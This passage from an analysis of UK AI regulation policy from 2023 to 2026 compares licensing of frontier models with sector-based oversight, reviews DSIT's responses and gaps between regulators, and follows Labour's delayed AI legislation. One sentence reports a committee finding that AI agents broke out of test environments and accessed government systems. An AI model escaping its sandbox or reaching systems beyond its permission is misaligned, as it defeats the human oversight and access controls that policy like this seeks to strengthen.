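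Kyle's plan improved on Powell's in other ways. He limited his rules to a few large companies, whereas Powell had left open which models would need a licence. Parliament could also have created a reporting duty faster than a licensing system.

The threshold would have been difficult to apply. A company cannot measure a model's abilities before training it, so it would have had to predict them or use something measurable in advance, such as the amount of computing power. DSIT's white paper had itself suggested a reporting rule based on computing power. On this point Kyle was closer to the white paper, which Labour called out of date, than to Powell's proposed licence.

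Kyle's position was also close to Sunak's. Both men wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release and expected binding rules eventually. Kyle would have legislated urgently and made companies report before training, while Sunak wanted to rely on cooperation until the institute had evidence. By June 2024 Kyle was describing his aim more modestly, as a law to uphold standards already in the voluntary code, and said "We don't seek to disrupt the voluntary code" (Davies (2024), in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*).

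## The points in dispute and what happened from 2024 to 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024, a month after Kyle described his softer plan. Sunak's government had revised its position that February, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) answered the 409 written responses to the white paper. Ministers conceded more in that answer than in any exchange with Powell.

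### How quickly the framework arrived

| Step | Date in the white paper | Position in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the consultation | By end of September 2023 | Published 6 February 2024 |
| First guidance for regulators | By end of September 2023 | Published the same day |
| Action by regulators | By March 2024 | DSIT asked for their plans by 30 April |
| Draft risk register | After March 2024 | Consultation promised during 2024 |
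| First evaluation report | After March 2024 | Consultation on how to evaluate promised for spring |
| Duty to have due regard | When parliamentary time allowed | Under review |

Some regulators had acted without waiting for DSIT. The data protection regulator had updated its AI guidance to cover fairness, and the competition regulator had reviewed the market for foundation models. That supports Chloe Smith's argument that Britain could regulate AI without a new law. But both bodies already had strong powers and some expertise, and DSIT admitted that other regulators were "less prepared".

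DSIT offered regulators £10 million to build their skills and tools. It had asked 14 bodies for plans, including the nuclear regulator and the schools inspectorate, so an equal split would have given each about £700,000. DSIT meant them to collaborate on tools and research, which would reduce duplicated spending, but £10 million was still a small sum for supervising AI across the whole economy.

Sunak left office without introducing the statutory duty, and Labour does not seem to have revived it. DSIT had said that the voluntary approach "currently offers critical adaptability" and that it would decide whether to introduce the duty after reading the regulators' plans and reviewing their powers. Powell's forecast of "months, if not years" was right about the guidance but too optimistic about the duty.

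It is harder to say whether the delay did any harm. DSIT promised new guidance on AI in recruitment for spring 2024, a year after it used an imaginary recruitment company to explain the framework. Comparing how employers tested their hiring software before and after that guidance would show whether it changed their testing, and so whether a year without it mattered.

### Uses or models

In February 2024 DSIT still preferred to regulate the uses of AI in "the large majority" of cases, but it made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose" systems, roughly what the Bletchley summit had called frontier AI. DSIT wrote that these systems posed some of the greatest potential risks but were the least covered by existing regulation, and that their developers faced "the least clear legal responsibilities". Powell had said much the same about large language models eight months earlier.

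DSIT gave a fictional example in which an accountancy firm buys hiring software from a British supplier, which has built it on a foundation model from abroad. The model's developer trained it on biased employment records, and a rejected candidate brings a discrimination claim. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, because it was the last company in the chain. The developer could fix the fault most easily but would have little legal reason to do so. DSIT's recruitment example in the white paper had covered only the recruitment company and its suppliers, while this one traced the problem back to the foundation model.

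DSIT also sketched a possible law for the few developers of the most powerful models, which officials would identify by computing power and capability tests. Developers might have to disclose information about training data, manage risks and meet corporate governance standards. DSIT concluded that "some mandatory measures will ultimately be required across all jurisdictions".

Ministers set demanding conditions for legislating. They would have to judge that existing safeguards and legal powers were inadequate, and doubt that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary commitments. They would also have to be confident that a law would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition. A minister who wanted to wait could probably always find an unmet condition.

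I think DSIT conceded most of Powell's diagnosis but not her remedy. It had accepted that sector regulators might miss important risks in the models themselves, and even asked when it might be necessary to pause a model's development. But it did not propose a licence, and it gave a good reason to doubt that one would work. The AI Safety Institute would not declare any model "safe", because DSIT was not sure that the available tests could justify that. A licensing body would have had the same difficulty. It could usefully have checked that a developer had run the required tests and dealt with the problems they found, but a medicines regulator does much more than that when it approves a drug.

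Evidence since then has further strengthened the case for regulating models. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in November 2026 that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. No sector regulator is well placed to prevent such breaches.

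The remaining disagreement is about whether testing a model before release can predict the harm it later does in many different products. If it can, one check on the developer could replace many separate checks on its customers. But ministers were right to start with how models are used if most of the harm comes from how customers set them up. The institute has been testing models since before February 2024, so it may already have some of the data needed to settle the question.

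### Gaps between the regulators

Findings from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, supported Powell's charge about gaps. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) found that large parts of the economy had no regulator able to apply the principles properly. Nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment. An uneven network of bodies oversaw education and policing, and parts of the private sector such as retail had little specific regulation. The institute also urged ministers to rethink parts of the Data Bill, which supports what I think was Powell's best objection.

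In their Internet Policy Review article on British AI regulation, Huw Roberts and colleagues viewed the sector-led approach more favourably, though they also worried about tension between Westminster and the devolved governments. They thought sector-by-sector regulation could work if ministers stopped undermining it.

According to DSIT, over half of respondents to the government's own consultation agreed that the five principles would cover the main risks if regulators implemented them effectively. But most also said that people harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to seek redress. Victims might not know that AI had harmed them, and going to court was expensive. Some respondents wanted an AI ombudsman to handle complaints from every sector. DSIT replied that regulators were already applying the principle on redress within their existing remits, and that it was still studying who should be liable.

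Ministers also had evidence for their position. The medicines regulator can have an unsafe device removed from the market, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. The data protection regulator had already taken action against organisations that broke the law with AI systems. The competition regulator thought that consumer and competition law applied to developers as well as to the companies using their models. Donelan added that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the government's approach. Their support shows that the plan suited large developers, on whom it placed no new obligations, but it is weak evidence of whether a rejected job applicant could get a remedy.

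DSIT promised in 2024 to review the gaps in regulators' powers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew up its own list of ten gaps. The list included no statutory powers to access models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous development or deployment. Most of the gaps concern frontier developers, but the committee also listed liability and redress, which respondents had complained about in 2023.

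A fair test would follow a few hundred real complaints about AI in hiring, lending, policing and schools. For each one, researchers would record whether the person found the right regulator, whether that regulator had the power to act, and whether it did. DSIT's invented examples help explain the law, but they cannot show how often it fails to protect people.

### Whether frontier safety crowded out the rest

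Four days before DSIT published its response, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the government had shifted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety. The committee thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years, though it could not rule one out. It wanted ministers to focus more on AI's economic potential and on more immediate risks such as cyberattacks, disinformation and images of child abuse. Labour's junior spokespeople had made a similar complaint before the Bletchley summit.

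The spending gives this some support, since the £10 million for regulators was a tenth of what Sunak had given the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. But testing frontier models is expensive, so the comparison is only a rough guide to ministers' priorities. The timing also gives it some support, since the late response came out three months after the summit and DSIT said it had built the summit's achievements into the text. Ministers may well have held back their plans for everyday AI until they had finished their work on frontier AI.

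But DSIT also continued to work on everyday AI. It reviewed whether criminal law covered AI-enabled offences. It also funded a pilot service to help businesses deal with several regulators at once, which partly answered Powell's complaint about complexity. And it made government departments use a standard for publishing how and why they use algorithms in decisions. The new requirement was policy rather than law, but it addressed much of Alex Davies-Jones's complaint about openness in public bodies.

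The Lords' criticism looks weaker in 2026 than it did at the time. On 30 November Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", and that nobody knew how far this would go. Near-term and extreme risks have also become harder to separate. Cyberattacks, which the Lords listed among the neglected near-term dangers, are now one of the main things the institute tests frontier models for.

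DSIT's staffing records for 2023 would help settle whether frontier safety crowded out other work. If officials moved from the sector framework to the summit and nobody replaced them, it did. If the department hired new people for the summit, the framework was probably slow because of ordinary government delays.

### Labour's own record on legislation

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, much as Kyle had pledged after Bletchley. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Its list of planned bills included none on AI.

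The government had still not introduced an AI bill in June 2025, when the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it for at least another year. They wanted a broader bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work. Labour passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that month. The Act kept one of the main changes in Sunak's Data Bill, which had fallen when he called the election. This change lets companies make more automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, but most of Powell's objection to the Conservative bill applies to the Act too.

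The campaign group Open Rights Group blamed Starmer for giving in to "pressure from Big Tech" in *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026). Some Labour MPs have lost patience too, including Butler, who wrote *It's Time the Law Caught Up With AI* (2026).

Burnham has taken the extreme risks more seriously than Starmer did in 2023. At the United Nations in September 2026, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards for frontier AI. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* (2026).

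At home, ministers were less sure what they wanted. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" and thought there was too much doomerism in Westminster (*There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, PoliticsHome, 2026). A week later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

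The government did make one legislative move, tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October to address AI-enabled cyber risks. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (2026), the amendment was meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. She objected that Parliament would have only about a day to examine it.

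The clause combines the two approaches that Powell and Donelan argued over. On Elle Smith's reading, if an energy company ran its systems on an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier and come within the law. The government would therefore regulate the model through one of its uses. The law would presumably not cover a developer if no essential service relied on its model, however capable the model was.

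On 30 November Burnham told MPs that countries must urgently agree on the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presented this as a call for international action. Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new British law on frontier AI.

Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that Reynolds told the BBC it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. Reynolds opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, although the head of MI6 had just called for such tests to become normal practice. He feared that Britain would lose access to the best models, which are American. He also defended sector-based oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).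 Starmer had dismissed that approach as "piecemeal" in 2023.

The Conservatives' argument in 2023 was based on ministers' ignorance of the technology and the cost to small firms. Reynolds's argument depends instead on how American companies would respond, so it would still hold if ministers understood AI perfectly.

Elle Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The EU has a broad AI law and Britain does not, so the gap of four percentage points suggests that such a law delays or prevents some releases, but fairly few. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, though, so companies might be quicker to leave it out.

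Constantin also reported that officials feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. In 2023 Sunak defended voluntary access as a way to learn enough to write good laws later, but three years on, the fear of losing that access has become a reason not to write them. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, disagrees and thinks Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Passing a narrow law requiring a few tests would show who is right, because companies would have to either comply or stay out of the British market.

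Kyle said in November 2023 that Labour would act "urgently". By December 2026, the party had been in office for 29 months without passing a law on frontier AI safety. That is nearly twice as long as Sunak had between the white paper and the election. Burnham and Reynolds are now in much the same position as Sunak was when Kyle mocked him for inaction.

### Powell since 2023

Powell sat in the cabinet as leader of the House of Commons from July 2024 until Starmer dismissed her in September 2025. She helped to manage the government's programme of bills, which in that time never included the promised AI bill. The technology secretary was responsible for AI policy, and ministers have to defend collective decisions in public, so the delay was not necessarily her decision. Party members elected her deputy leader in October 2025.

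She has been education secretary since 20 July 2026. Her department covers schools and universities, according to Times Higher Education, so she now sets policy in one of the areas where the Ada Lovelace Institute found uneven oversight of AI.

Powell does not seem to have made any prominent statement on AI regulation since she gave up the digital brief in September 2023. She may have touched on it as leader of the House, when she answered MPs' questions on almost any subject each week. But there is no sign that she has repeated or withdrawn her call for a licence.
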